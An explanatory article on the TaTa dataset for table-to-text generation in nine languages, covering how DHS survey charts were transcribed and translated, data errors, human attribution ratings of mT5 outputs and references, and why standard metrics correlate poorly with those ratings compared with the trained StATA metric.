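# The TaTa Dataset for Table-to-Text Generation in African Languages

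## What the dataset is for and where it came from

TaTa, short for Table-to-Text in African languages, is a dataset of about 8,700 statistical tables in nine languages, with sentences that describe them. Researchers use it to train and test computer programs that put the content of a table into words. Nearly all earlier data of this kind was in English. Seven people at Google built TaTa from reports on health and population, mainly in African countries, and released it in October 2022.

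### The task

Table-to-text generation means writing a sentence or short text about the data in a table. The input is the table, its title and its unit of measure. The task is one form of data-to-text generation, which also includes writing weather reports from forecast figures and news items from match results.

One table in TaTa, titled "Ownership of House and Land", gives four percentages for people aged 15 to 49. Among women, 18% own a home alone or jointly and 15% own land. Among men, 40% own a home and 34% own land. The original report describes the chart in three sentences. One gives the figures for women, and according to the other two, men are more than twice as likely to own a home and more than twice as likely to own land. "More than twice" doesn't appear in the table, so the report's writer had to compare figures such as 40% and 18%. The writer also chose to describe the gap between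 women and men rather than the gap between houses and land.

Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *TATA*, distinguish two versions of the task. In one, the input is short, such as a handful of facts about a restaurant, and the text must state all of it and nothing else. In the other, the text must still keep to the input but can leave most of it out, so the program has to select what to include. Writing up a basketball game from its statistics is an example of the second, and so is TaTa, although in TaTa the program writes only one sentence at a time.

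Output is harder to grade when the program chooses what to report. If it has to state five given facts, a grader can check whether each one is there. But a table in TaTa has eleven cells on average, and a program that may pick any notable feature can write many good sentences about it. The one it writes may share almost no words with the sentence in the report.

Researchers still mostly grade a program's output by comparing it with a human-written description, called a reference, which they also use as a target in training. An automatic metric scores the output without a human reader, and a reference-based metric does this by measuring how closely the output resembles the reference. The two best-known ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short runs of words that the two texts share. Newer ones compare numerical representations of the words or are trained to imitate human ratings. Human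 judgment is the better standard, but it is too expensive to collect again after every small change to a model, as Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) point out in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*.

A sentence is attributable if the table supports all of it, whether or not it matches the reference. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a sentence *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable, even though the number 25 doesn't appear in the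 source, because a reader can work it out. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until the listener knows who "he" is, so annotators first judge whether they can interpret a sentence, then whether the source supports it. When the source is a table, it includes the title and similar labels.

A sentence is attributable if the table supports everything in it, even if the table is wrong. A true sentence that includes information beyond the table is not attributable.

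### Earlier datasets

By 2020 there were several large English datasets, which *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared when introducing its own. The table lists five of them.

| Dataset | Training examples | Subject | Origin of the references | What the text should cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 583,000 | Biographies | Wikipedia, as found | Not specified |
| RotoWire | 4,900 | Basketball | Game summaries, as found | Not specified |
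| WebNLG | 25,300 | 15 categories of the DBpedia database | Annotators | Everything in the input |
| E2E | 50,600 | Restaurants | Annotators | Partly specified |
| ToTTo | 120,000 | Wikipedia tables on any topic | Wikipedia, after revision by annotators | Cells that an annotator highlighted |

References that annotators write from scratch keep to the data but tend to sound alike. Text taken from Wikipedia or a sports site is more natural and varied, but it can include information that isn't in the table. Dhingra and colleagues found such information in 62% of WikiBio's references.

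The entry for the drummer Michael Dahlquist shows how BLEU and ROUGE can misjudge outputs when the reference contains facts missing from the table. The table lists Dahlquist's dates of birth and death, occupation and birthplace, Seattle. The reference adds that Dahlquist played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is not in the table. Of three possible outputs, the first falsely puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead, and the second just calls Dahlquist a drummer. The third says Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which is correct and the most informative. BLEU gives the false sentence the highest score (0.79, against 0.71 and 0.73) because its wording about a drummer in a band resembles the reference. ROUGE gives the third output the lowest score.

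The human judgments in the same study may be more telling. Raters who compared sentences for WikiBio tables preferred the output of the best type of model to the references, presumably because they had been told to penalize unsupported information. Dhingra and colleagues responded with a new metric, PARENT, which compares the output with the table as well as the reference and ranks the three Dahlquist sentences correctly.

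With ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues corrected the references instead. Their annotators took a sentence from Wikipedia, highlighted the table cells that supported it, deleted every unsupported phrase, and replaced pronouns with names where necessary. Other annotators then corrected the grammar. The deletion step changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens (roughly, words) to 15.9, so a large part of the original text was not supported by the highlighted cells. Parikh and Wang (2021) report in *ToTTo*, a blog post on the dataset, that even with the cleaned references, the best model's sentences were faithful to the table 76% of the time in a manual check, compared with 94% for sentences written by people.

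All of this was in English, as were most of the datasets closest to TaTa in subject, which pair charts with text. Chart-to-Text pairs charts from the statistics site Statista with summaries by crowdworkers, and SciCap pairs figures from scientific papers with their captions. In other languages, there was a Finnish sports news dataset and a Czech dataset. *Better Translation + Split and Generate for Multilingual RDF-to-Text* (Kumar, Obaid ul Islam and Dušek, 2023) also mentions work on Dutch and Japanese.

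The TaTa paper states that, apart from an English–German portion of RotoWire, none of the earlier non-English datasets had parallel data, meaning the same examples in two or more languages. This is slightly overstated. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes the Russian half of WebNLG as a machine translation of the English data that crowdworkers then corrected, so a sizeable parallel dataset existed two years before TaTa, though only in English and Russian.

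Datasets already existed for machine translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and a few other tasks in African languages. Gehrmann and colleagues describe data-to-text generation as a new task for these languages, and they cite evidence that the existing datasets contain too many Western people and places.

### The authors and the two versions

Sebastian Gehrmann and Sebastian Ruder posted *TATA* as a preprint in October 2022, together with Vitaly Nikolaev, Jan A. Botha, Michael Chavinda, Ankur Parikh and Clara Rivera. All seven were listed as affiliated with Google Research. The published version appeared in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to one of the main conferences on language processing. Gehrmann was at Bloomberg by then but, according to a note in the paper, had worked on it while at Google.

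Several of the people who made TaTa had worked on the problems above. Parikh co-wrote both the PARENT and ToTTo papers, Gehrmann also co-wrote the ToTTo paper, and Nikolaev co-led the human annotation study for the attribution framework.

Eight months before the preprint, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) had also criticised the field more broadly in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. They argued that similarity to references is a "red herring", that datasets almost exclusively cover English, and that the usual evaluations identify the best model but reveal little about how good it is. They wanted researchers to report their models' limitations, with careful human ratings and data that others could re-analyse.

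TaTa follows much of that advice, but it seems to have been a team effort rather than Gehrmann's own demonstration of it. The contact addresses on the preprint are Ruder's and Rivera's, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GEM/TaTA* lists Ruder as the contact for the data.

### The survey reports

The team took its material from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program. The programme has run large, nationally representative surveys in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries, returning to each roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The surveys cover births, family planning, the health of mothers and children, nutrition, and diseases such as HIV and malaria. The programme publishes the results as PDF reports, many of them bilingual, in which charts appear next to sentences that explain them. The team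 used 71 reports from 1990 to 2021, of which 49 were bilingual and 22 were in English only.

These reports suited the purpose because they already contained sentences written to tell readers what a survey had found. The team therefore did not need crowdworkers, whose descriptions are often stilted. The reports also covered African topics, which most other datasets in these languages did not.

The team also wanted text that language models had not already seen in training, since a model can score well on a familiar sentence by reproducing it from memory. Charts in PDF files looked promising because their tables did not exist as text until annotators typed them in. To check the sentences, the team searched for runs of 15 tokens that also occur in mC4, the collection of web pages used to train mT5, the Google language model in their experiments. They found overlaps in 1.5% of the reference sentences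 in the development set and 1.7% in the test set. The estimate was 45% for the Universal Dependencies treebanks, a widely used set of grammatically annotated texts. The low overlap is good evidence that models trained on mC4 had not already seen most of the sentences. It is weaker evidence for later models, since the dataset has been on the open web since 2022.

The choice had drawbacks. No report was in more than two languages, so professional translators supplied the rest, including most of the non-English text. The reports' writers, like Wikipedia's editors, also knew more than any single chart contains. Unlike ToTTo's annotators, the team did not revise the sentences, and Gehrmann and colleagues list as a limitation that the tables only partly support some references.

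The DHS Program nearly ended in 2025, when the US government cut off the funding that its aid agency, USAID, had provided for four decades. A $39 million grant from the Gates Foundation has since kept the data online and free, and 15 surveys were under way in May 2026, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The grant runs out in June 2028. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a UK Parliament committee, reports that the programme has dropped its training and methodological research and that its future after that date is uncertain.

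### The nine languages

TaTa covers Arabic, English, French, Hausa, Igbo, Portuguese, Swahili, Yorùbá and Russian. The authors count Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá as African languages. People in Africa also speak Arabic, English, French and Portuguese, and the authors describe the last three as the colonial languages of the surveyed countries. The list depended on which languages the DHS Program had published in, not on the number of speakers or the variety of language families.

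TaTa includes Russian only for testing. The team collected 210 tables from English–Russian reports in the same format, did not translate them into the other languages, and set aside 100 as a test set. A model trained on TaTa sees no Russian examples of the task, so this zero-shot test measures how well it can apply what it learned in the other eight languages to Russian. The team also considered Turkish but found only four usable tables.

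## How printed charts became a parallel dataset

### From chart to spreadsheet

Paid annotators worked through the 71 reports one at a time. Each report contained between two and 97 charts. For each chart, the annotators filled in one spreadsheet tab, following instructions that Gehrmann and colleagues include in an appendix.

The annotator began with the English text and entered the chart's title, unit of measure and page number. They then copied the chart into a grid, using its labels as row and column headers. If the chart was a map, each region got a row. The annotator then saved a screenshot, searched the nearby paragraphs for sentences about the chart, and pasted these under the grid, one per cell.

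The chart "Ownership of House and Land" became the table below. Its unit of measure is "Percent of women and men age 15-49 who:". The last column, which is not in TaTa, gives the ratios that the phrase "more than twice" refers to.

| | Women | Men | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a home alone or jointly | 18 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Own land alone or jointly | 15 | 34 | 2.3 |

The chart had already simplified the survey data by merging three groups of homeowners. According to the DHS Program's *Ownership of Assets*, a guide to this statistic, the data distinguish people who own a house alone, jointly, or both alone and jointly.

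The second of the table's three references begins "In comparison", and in the third, men are "also" more than twice as likely to own land. The sentences read naturally in the report, where they follow one another, but in TaTa each is a separate description of the table, so "in comparison" and "also" no longer refer to anything.

Annotators had to decide which sentences belonged to a chart. In one example from the instructions, a sentence about the 47% of children under five who are stunted (too short for their age) belongs, but a neighbouring sentence about differences between governorates does not. Annotators copied whole sentences even when the chart supported only part of them, so the tables only partly support some references.

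The instructions excluded one subject, HIV, so annotators skipped charts such as "HIV Prevalence by Province" and "Trends in Recent HIV Testing". Gehrmann and colleagues don't give a reason. Leaving out a major topic of the surveys makes TaTa an unrepresentative sample of the reports.

If the report also had a version in a second language, the annotator repeated the work in that language, often without being able to read it. The two versions had the same layout, so the chart was normally on the same page. To find the right sentence, the annotator counted full stops and looked for the same numbers and place names. Full stops are hard to spot in Arabic, and the instructions suggested pasting a sentence into Google Translate to check that it was complete.

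Annotators knew the relevant writing systems and went through two or three rounds of training, in which the authors gave feedback on 558 tables. The matching method seems reasonable for sentences with several figures. It is weaker for sentences with no number or place name, and the authors don't report how often annotators picked the wrong sentence.

### Translation into the other languages

Professional translators then filled in the missing languages from the English, keeping each table's layout. Each example is marked as either transcribed (copied from a report) or translated.

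*Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Plans* (Haussmann, 2024), an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, shows one table in English, Swahili and Hausa. The table covers who decides how to spend the cash that married women earn. The numbers are the same in all three versions. In the English sentence, 10% of the women "report" that their husbands decide alone. The Swahili keeps this meaning, but the Hausa turns the verb into a noun, so that a report states that the husbands decide. A check of the numbers would not catch this small error.

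The counts for the training set, from Gehrmann and colleagues, show how much of the text is translated. The percentages follow from their counts.

| Language | Transcribed | Translated | Share transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 903 | 0 | 100% |
| Arabic | 157 | 711 | 18% |
| French | 88 | 778 | 10% |
| Swahili | 68 | 800 | 8% |
| Hausa | 62 | 804 | 7% |
| Igbo | 32 | 834 | 4% |
| Yorùbá | 25 | 841 | 3% |
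| Portuguese | 23 | 833 | 3% |

TaTa describes its text as naturally occurring, unlike datasets written by crowdworkers, and this is accurate for English. But in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá together, only 187 of 3,466 training examples (about 5%) came from a report. Those could well be translations too, made by the DHS Program, because most of the tables first appeared in English.

Translated text tends to differ from text written directly in a language. It may follow the word order of the original or use a literal equivalent where a native writer would choose another phrase. Linguists call this translationese. A model trained on translationese learns to produce it, and a reference-based metric then gives the model higher scores for doing so.

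Gehrmann and colleagues cite research on the harm that translationese can do to models and their evaluation, and they list its likely presence in TaTa as a limitation. They also argue that having at least two original languages per chart minimizes the drawbacks of translation. This seems too optimistic, since only 3% to 8% of the examples in each of the four African languages were transcribed. They do not report results separately for transcribed and translated examples, although the marker would make this possible.

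The claim about two languages per chart also conflicts with the paper's own figures. Of the 71 reports, 22 were in English only. The training set has 903 English charts but only 455 transcriptions in other languages, so about half of the charts had no second version to copy.

The training set is not quite fully parallel either, because the other languages each have between 35 and 47 fewer tables than English. But the great majority of tables exist in all eight languages, so researchers can compare models across languages on the same content.

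### From table to model input

A model like mT5 takes text as input, so the team also had to linearize each table into a single line. The line begins with the title and the unit of measure, each followed by a vertical bar. After that, each cell is written as a triple of column, row and value.

In the ownership table, the first row becomes (Women, Own a home alone or jointly, 18) and (Men, Own a home alone or jointly, 40). The second row becomes (Women, Own land alone or jointly, 15) and (Men, Own land alone or jointly, 34). Every triple repeats its headers, so the model can interpret 34 without inferring which column it was in.

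The triples follow DART, an English dataset from 2021. DART is designed for tables with one header in a fixed format, but TaTa's tables can have zero, one or two levels of headers for their columns and for their rows. The team therefore followed ToTTo and put all the headers that apply to a cell into its triple.

The program identifies headers by checking for empty cells at the top of the left column. If only the top cell is empty, as in the ownership table, the program treats the first row as column headers. If the top two cells are empty, it treats the first two rows as column headers. If the top cell contains text, as in the table on women's earnings, it treats the table as having only row headers. The cells in that table become pairs such as (Mainly wife, 0.7).

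That 0.7 is probably a mistake. The table's unit is a percentage, and the accompanying sentence has "10%" where the table has 0.1. The transcription instructions warned that Google Sheets could reformat percentages automatically, which seems to have happened here. A model has to learn that 0.1 sometimes means 10%, which a person can guess. A metric that searches the sentence for the table's numbers will not match 0.1 to "10%".

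Repeating the headers makes the input long. In an example from Hugging Face's data card for TaTa, a table with four child mortality rates from each of seven surveys becomes 28 triples. Length also depends on the language, because mT5 splits words into more tokens in some languages than in others. For nearly the same tables, the average training input is 369 tokens in English, 662 in Yorùbá and 952 in Arabic.

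### Splits and sizes

The team divided the tables into a training set, a development set for use while building a system, and a test set for the final evaluation.

| Part | Tables | Which tables |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,962 | All the rest, including some without values or sentences |
| Development | 752 | Values present and at least three references |
| Test | 763 | Values present and at least three references |
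| Russian | 210 | From English–Russian reports; 100 with at least one reference form the test |

All language versions of a table are in the same split of the dataset, such as training or test. Otherwise a model could train on the French version of the ownership table and then be tested on the Hausa version, which has the same four numbers.

The team drew 100 tables at random for development and 100 for testing, which would make 800 examples in each set across eight languages. A manual review then removed a few examples. Haussmann counts 100 English tables in each set, so the review seems to have removed only versions in other languages.

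Requiring three references makes sense because several references cover more of the possible descriptions than one does, but it also limits the test set to charts that the report's writers discussed at some length. The training set averages only about one sentence per table, with 7,060 rows after Haussmann left out tables without sentences and gave each remaining sentence its own row.

The paper gives its total as 8,700 examples in the abstract and 8,479 tables in the text. The Russian part accounts for most of the difference. Hugging Face lists 754 development tables rather than 752, and with that figure the three main parts add up to 8,479. Adding the 210 from the Russian part gives 8,689, which rounds to 8,700.

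Both totals count each language version separately. Excluding the Russian part, there are only about 1,100 distinct charts (903 for training and 100 each for development and testing). The Russian part contains both English and Russian examples, so its 210 tables presumably come from about 105 charts.

### Errors in the data

While preparing the data for their own experiments, Haussmann found 12 rows with faulty reference lists. Each list began with sentences that matched the table, followed by a run of commas (in effect, empty references), the words "START OF TEXT", and sentences about something else. Those words came from the spreadsheet template, where they marked the place for annotators to paste the sentences.

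At least some of the unrelated sentences belonged to other tables. One, about the share of Tanzanian women with two or more sexual partners in the past year, appeared under both the right table and a wrong one. Other rows had only the repeated commas.

Haussmann deleted the commas, the template text and everything after it, and Google accepted the correction into its repository. The fix is right only if every sentence after the template text is wrong, which Haussmann saw in the English rows but did not verify in the other languages. The experiments in the 2022 preprint predate the correction, but twelve rows out of more than 8,000 are unlikely to have changed any result much.

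Other oddities remain in the published examples. The mortality table on the data card has four references, and the first is a fragment, perhaps the end of a caption, that begins in lower case and lists the rates in the chart. This matters because Hugging Face's *Dataloader for TaTA*, the script that downloads the data, uses the first reference in the list as the training target. A comment in the script warns users not to evaluate against that target alone.

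### Release and the overlap check

The data is in url-nlp, a public Google repository on GitHub, as four files: training, development, test and Russian. Each example includes the original table, its linearized form, the references, the chart type and the translation marker. The team also announced that it was releasing the chart screenshots, for research on models that read images, along with the human ratings and annotation instructions. The Hugging Face version has no field for the screenshots. Its script downloads the current files from GitHub, so new downloads should include Haussmann's correction, but older copies may still contain the errors.

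The Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence lets anyone use and adapt the data, even commercially, if they credit the source and share adapted versions under the same terms. The authors ask users not to draw value judgments from a model's output, because negative figures on subjects such as violence and disease could reinforce stereotypes about the countries surveyed. The data card lists no maintenance plan.

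GEM (2022), a project that collects datasets for text generation, has a copy of TaTa on Hugging Face dated 2 and 3 November 2022. A model trained later may have used web pages that include TaTa, with each table next to its references, so the team's check for overlap with mC4 may not hold for that model. To rule out overlap, a researcher would have to repeat the check on the model's training data, which developers often don't publish.

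The low overlap with mC4 (1.7% of test references) is also partly due to translation. Most of the dataset consists of sentences that translators wrote for TaTa, which could hardly have been on the web already. Only about a fifth of the training examples were transcribed. If the test set has a similar mix, and all the overlaps are in transcribed sentences, the rate among those sentences would be nearly 9%. That is still far below the 45% for the Universal Dependencies treebanks, so the main conclusion holds for mT5.

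## How human ratings exposed the standard metrics

### Four questions for each sentence

Gehrmann and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings to judge their models, because the usual automatic metrics were untested on this task and in many of these languages. For every table in the development and test sets, raters judged one randomly chosen reference sentence and one sentence from each of three models. The team reports the results for the test set and kept the development ratings to train its own metric.

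The raters were professional annotators, fluent in the language they judged. They answered up to four questions about each sentence, in a variant of the attribution framework that Rashkin and colleagues had published the year before:

1. Is the sentence understandable? Small grammatical mistakes are acceptable.
2. Is everything in it attributable to the table, its title and its unit of measure?
3. Does it require reasoning, such as a comparison of two or more cells?
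4. How many cells does it cover?

Raters stopped rating a sentence if they answered "no" to question 1 or 2. A sentence that passed both counted as understandable and attributable (U+A), the paper's main measure of success. One wrong number or label made a sentence fail, although raters could accept rounding, such as 3% for 3.5% or "two thirds" for 70%.

The annotators' instructions work through three sentences about a table of fertility rates in Kenya, broken down by residence, province and education.

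| Sentence | Understandable | Attributable | Reasoning | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility is lowest in Nairobi (2.8 children per woman), then Central (3.4), and highest in North Eastern (5.9) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| "This" is particularly clear in the median ages at which events take place | No | – | – | – |
| The differences in fertility are closely associated with disparities in education and in the knowledge and use of family planning | Yes | No | – | – |

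The 12 cells are the heading "Province", the three names, and the rates for all eight provinces, which a reader has to compare to find the highest and lowest. The sentence about median ages fails because it is unclear what "this" refers to. The one about family planning may well be true, and the table does show higher fertility among women with less schooling. But the table contains nothing about family planning and can't show what causes the differences.

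TaTa's version of the protocol is looser than the original in two ways. First, TaTa's raters could consult the table while deciding whether a sentence was understandable. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at that stage and found this crucial, because people forgive a vague sentence when the source fills the gaps. Second, TaTa had one person judge each example, rather than the original five, so that the budget would cover more sentences.

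Each sentence had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The researchers instead compared the raters' answers with their own and found an F1 score of 0.90 for references and 0.91 for model outputs. F1 combines the share of the raters' positive verdicts that were right with the share of deserving sentences that received one. A score of 0.90 means that roughly one in ten positive verdicts was wrong and roughly one in ten deserving sentences was missed. However, the researchers' own set of ratings was small and only in English, according to Hugging Face's data card, so the other seven languages have no such check.

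### How the models and the references did

All three models were versions of mT5, a 2020 model that covers 101 languages. The team trained each of them on TaTa's eight training languages together. mT5-small has 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and mT5-XXL has 13 billion. The third, SSA-mT5, is the same size as mT5-small but had already been trained on extra web text in about 250 languages of sub-Saharan Africa. The results are from 2022, and all three models are far weaker than current ones.

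In the table below, the figures for understandability and the small models' U+A rates are averages of the paper's results by language.

| Written by | Understandable | U+A | Reasoning, share of U+A sentences | Reasoning, share of all rated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (references) | 85% | 53% | 75% | 40% |
| mT5-XXL | 74% | 44% | 77% | 34% |
| SSA-mT5 | 26% | 4% | 77% | 3% |
| mT5-small | 18% | 3% | 78% | 3% |

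The two small models mostly produced nonsense. One output, for a table on ages at first birth, included the words "women age 30-49 are twice as likely to be fed the first birth". The phrasing resembles that of a DHS report, but the model had evidently not learned when "twice as likely" applies. The extra African text helped SSA-mT5 write understandable sentences more often, but hardly increased the number that were also correct.

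mT5-XXL rarely failed so badly. Some of its sentences were clumsy, and others were generalisations with no clear link to the table, such as one in which "the earlier start of family formation is very similar to the typical pattern". This is much like the sentence about median ages in the instructions, which also mentions "the typical family formation process". The model had probably picked up the habit from references of that kind.

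The paper's headline result is that even the best model, mT5-XXL, fails more than half the time, but 47% of the human-written references fail the same test. Much of the 9-percentage-point gap between the model and the references is in understandability. Among understandable sentences, about 59% of the model's were attributable, compared with 62% of the references.

The references fail mainly because they refer back to an earlier sentence or add facts missing from the chart. ToTTo's annotators had edited these faults out of that dataset's references.

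Gehrmann and colleagues cite two of the ownership table's references, those containing "In comparison" and "also", as examples of these faults. Yet the table supports the figures in both, and the instructions let a sentence pass even if it opens with a stray "However". Raters could reasonably accept or reject the two references depending on how strict they are. Because only one person rated each sentence, it's hard to know how many of the failures are borderline cases like these.

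A model that imitated the references perfectly would score about 53%, and mT5-XXL reached more than four-fifths of that. A higher score is possible, because a program could pass every time by putting one figure into a plain sentence, such as "15% of women own land". The paper therefore defines success as a score close to 100%, which is also the standard that anyone publishing the output would need. The result is a good reason to be cautious about using these models, but a poor measure of how far they fell short of the people who wrote the reports.

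The authors add that each test table has at least three references, of which the raters saw one, so most tables probably have at least one good reference. If faults occurred independently, a table with three references would have about a 90% chance of having a good one. The actual chance is probably somewhat lower, because several sentences from a long, connected paragraph about a chart may share the same fault.

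The paper's introduction also gives the impression that more than 75% of the collected sentences require reasoning, but that share applies only to sentences rated U+A. Raters found reasoning in 40% of all the references they judged, and they didn't answer the reasoning question for the 47% that weren't rated U+A. The share among all references could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 87%.

Good sentences covered a similar number of table cells on average, 8.0 for references and 7.9 for mT5-XXL. TaTa also checked 50 English samples for wording taken from outside the cells. The model used the table's title more often than the references did (54% against about a third) and the unit of measure less often (25% against 43%).

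### Why the languages are not comparable

The results vary a lot by language, even for the references. In this table, as in the paper, "attributable" is the share of understandable sentences that are also attributable, so the U+A rate is the understandable rate multiplied by the attributable rate.

| | English | French | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| References: understandable | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| References: attributable, if understandable | 56% | 60% | 95% |
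| References: U+A | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| References: reasoning, if U+A | 76% | 27% | 93% |
| mT5-XXL: U+A | 41% | 55% | 55% |

Gehrmann and colleagues advise against comparing ratings across languages, because annotators in different languages seem to have understood the instructions differently. mT5-XXL's better ratings in Igbo than in English may therefore not mean that it wrote better Igbo. The test tables are nearly the same in every language, so a similar share of references should require reasoning, but the share annotators marked as requiring it ranges from 27% of U+A references in French to 100% in Yorùbá. Igbo raters may also have rejected sentences as not understandable that English raters would have passed and then marked as not attributable.

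Comparisons between models within a language are safer, since the same pool of raters presumably judged all of them. The references rank first in every language, with mT5-XXL a little behind and the small models far below.

### What the standard metrics measure

The team then scored the same sentences with automatic metrics and checked whether the scores agreed with the ratings. Three of the metrics compare each output with every reference for its table, and the highest score counts.

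- **ROUGE** comes in three versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared tokens, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts.
- **chrF** does the same with characters, in runs of one to six. It combines precision *P* (the share of the output's runs that are in the reference) with recall *R* (the share of the reference's runs that are in the output) as 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight. Working with characters helps in languages where one word has many forms.
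- **BLEURT-20** is a neural network that researchers trained on human ratings to judge how well a sentence conveys the meaning of a reference.

The authors also defined a simple metric of their own, Table F1, which needs no references. Let *R* now be the set of tokens in the table's cells and headers, and *C* the set of tokens in the candidate sentence. Then:

precision = |*R* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

recall = |*R* ∩ *C*| / |*R*|

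F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If each word, number and percent sign counts as a token, the sentence "15% of women own land" has six tokens and the ownership table has 13 different ones. They share "15", "women", "own" and "land", so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/13, and Table F1 is 0.42. The false sentence "34% of women own land" gets the same score, because 34 is in the table as the figure for men and Table F1 ignores which cell a number came from.

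### Almost no relation to the ratings

Gehrmann and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none.

| Metric | Correlation with U+A |
|---|---|
| chrF | 0.16 |
| ROUGE (best variants) | 0.13 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.12 |
| Table F1 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that chrF accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the human verdicts. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen U+A sentence will have a higher chrF score than a randomly chosen failed sentence only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In English at least, the raters made far too few errors to explain so weak a correlation.

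Even a correlation of 0.16 with human ratings may overstate how well chrF judges quality. The figure seems to pool all the models, so part of it could come from distinguishing mT5-XXL's sentences from the small models' gibberish, which is relatively easy. On the other hand, pooling languages whose raters applied different standards could have lowered it. The TaTa paper doesn't give separate correlations for each model or language.

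The metrics did little better on the easier task of predicting understandability alone. BLEURT-20 reached 0.22, and the rest stayed at or below 0.13. This is surprising, given how garbled many of the outputs were.

Average scores for whole models are misleading in a different way, because they understate the gap between models. chrF ranks mT5-XXL first, with 0.39 to 0.41 depending on how the team prepared the training data, but the two small models look fairly close at 0.28 to 0.37. According to the raters, mT5-XXL wrote more than ten times as many sound sentences as either small model.

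A quarter of the rated sentences were themselves references, and the paper doesn't state whether the correlations include them. It probably either left them out or compared each one only with the other references for its table. A reference gets a perfect score when compared with a set that includes it, and such scores should have made the correlations higher than those reported. References were U+A 53% of the time and model outputs about 17%, so perfect scores for references and scores around 0.35 for model outputs would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.3.

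### A correct sentence and a wrong number

Haussmann shows the cause with two sentences about the ownership table. The first states that 15% of women aged 15 to 49 own land, alone or jointly. It is clear and correct, but its best chrF score against the three references is 0.44 because none of them uses similar wording.

The other sentence copies the reference about men being more than twice as likely to own a home, but changes the figure in brackets from 40% to 20%. A human rater would have to fail it, but its chrF score is 0.95. Only one of the reference's roughly 70 characters, not counting spaces, is different, so about 95% of the character sequences that chrF compares still match.

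So chrF ranks the two sentences in the wrong order. The problem is smaller in translation, the task chrF was designed for, because acceptable translations of a sentence share much of their wording. More references would make a correct description of a table more likely to match one, but they wouldn't lower the score of a false description that differs from a reference by a single digit.

Taking the table into account does not by itself make a metric reliable, as Table F1 shows. PARENT, the metric that ranked the Dahlquist sentences correctly, also uses the table. It reports one score for a whole test set, so its correlation with human ratings could not be calculated sentence by sentence, but the TaTa paper found it similarly poor at comparing models. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, is more favourable to PARENT and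 expects metrics of this kind to do better on table-to-text generation, but does not test PARENT on TaTa.

Haussmann tested two other metrics against the TaTa ratings. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context rather than the words themselves, had a correlation of 0.12, no better than BLEURT-20. FactKB, which its developers trained to check whether a summary is faithful to an article, reached 0.22 when Haussmann gave it the linearized table in place of the article. That was the highest correlation for any existing metric, but far below the 0.66 that Gehrmann and colleagues achieved by training a metric on the ratings. FactKB is also built on an English-only language model, so it is of no use for most of TaTa.

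## The trained metric, its conclusions about languages, and later use

### How the metric works

Gehrmann and colleagues named their trained metric StATA, short for Statistical Assessment of Table-to-Text in African languages. They trained mT5-XXL, the model that had written the best descriptions, to predict how a human rater would judge a sentence.

The training data came from the development ratings of about 3,000 sentences in eight languages. U+A sentences had the label 1 and all others had 0, so a clear sentence with one wrong figure got the same label as an unintelligible one.

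To write text, mT5 gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and picks from the tokens with the highest scores. The team set aside one token for grading and trained the model to bring that token's logit close to the label. The training minimised the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / *N* )

Here *yᵢ* is the label of sentence *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the logit, and *N* is the number of sentences. Training took 2,500 steps of 32 sentences each, or about 27 passes through the ratings.

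The team trained three variants, which differ in what the model reads besides the sentence.

| Variant | Input besides the sentence | Correlation with U+A on the test ratings |
|---|---|---|
| QE | Table | 0.66 |
| QE+Ref | Table and three references | 0.61 |
| Ref | Three references | 0.53 |

QE stands for quality estimation, scoring an output without references. Giving the metric references as well as the table made it worse, perhaps because so many references fail the raters' test themselves. The team chose QE as the main metric for TaTa, and "StATA" below means this variant. With a much smaller underlying model, mT5-base (580 million parameters rather than 13 billion), the correlation was only 0.21.

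### What a correlation of 0.66 means

With a correlation of 0.66, StATA scores a randomly chosen U+A sentence above a randomly chosen failed one 91% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for chrF.

Gehrmann and colleagues consider StATA's accuracy comparable to their own agreement with the raters. This seems too generous, because the raters' F1 score of about 0.9 would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, assuming they passed bad sentences about as often as they failed good ones.

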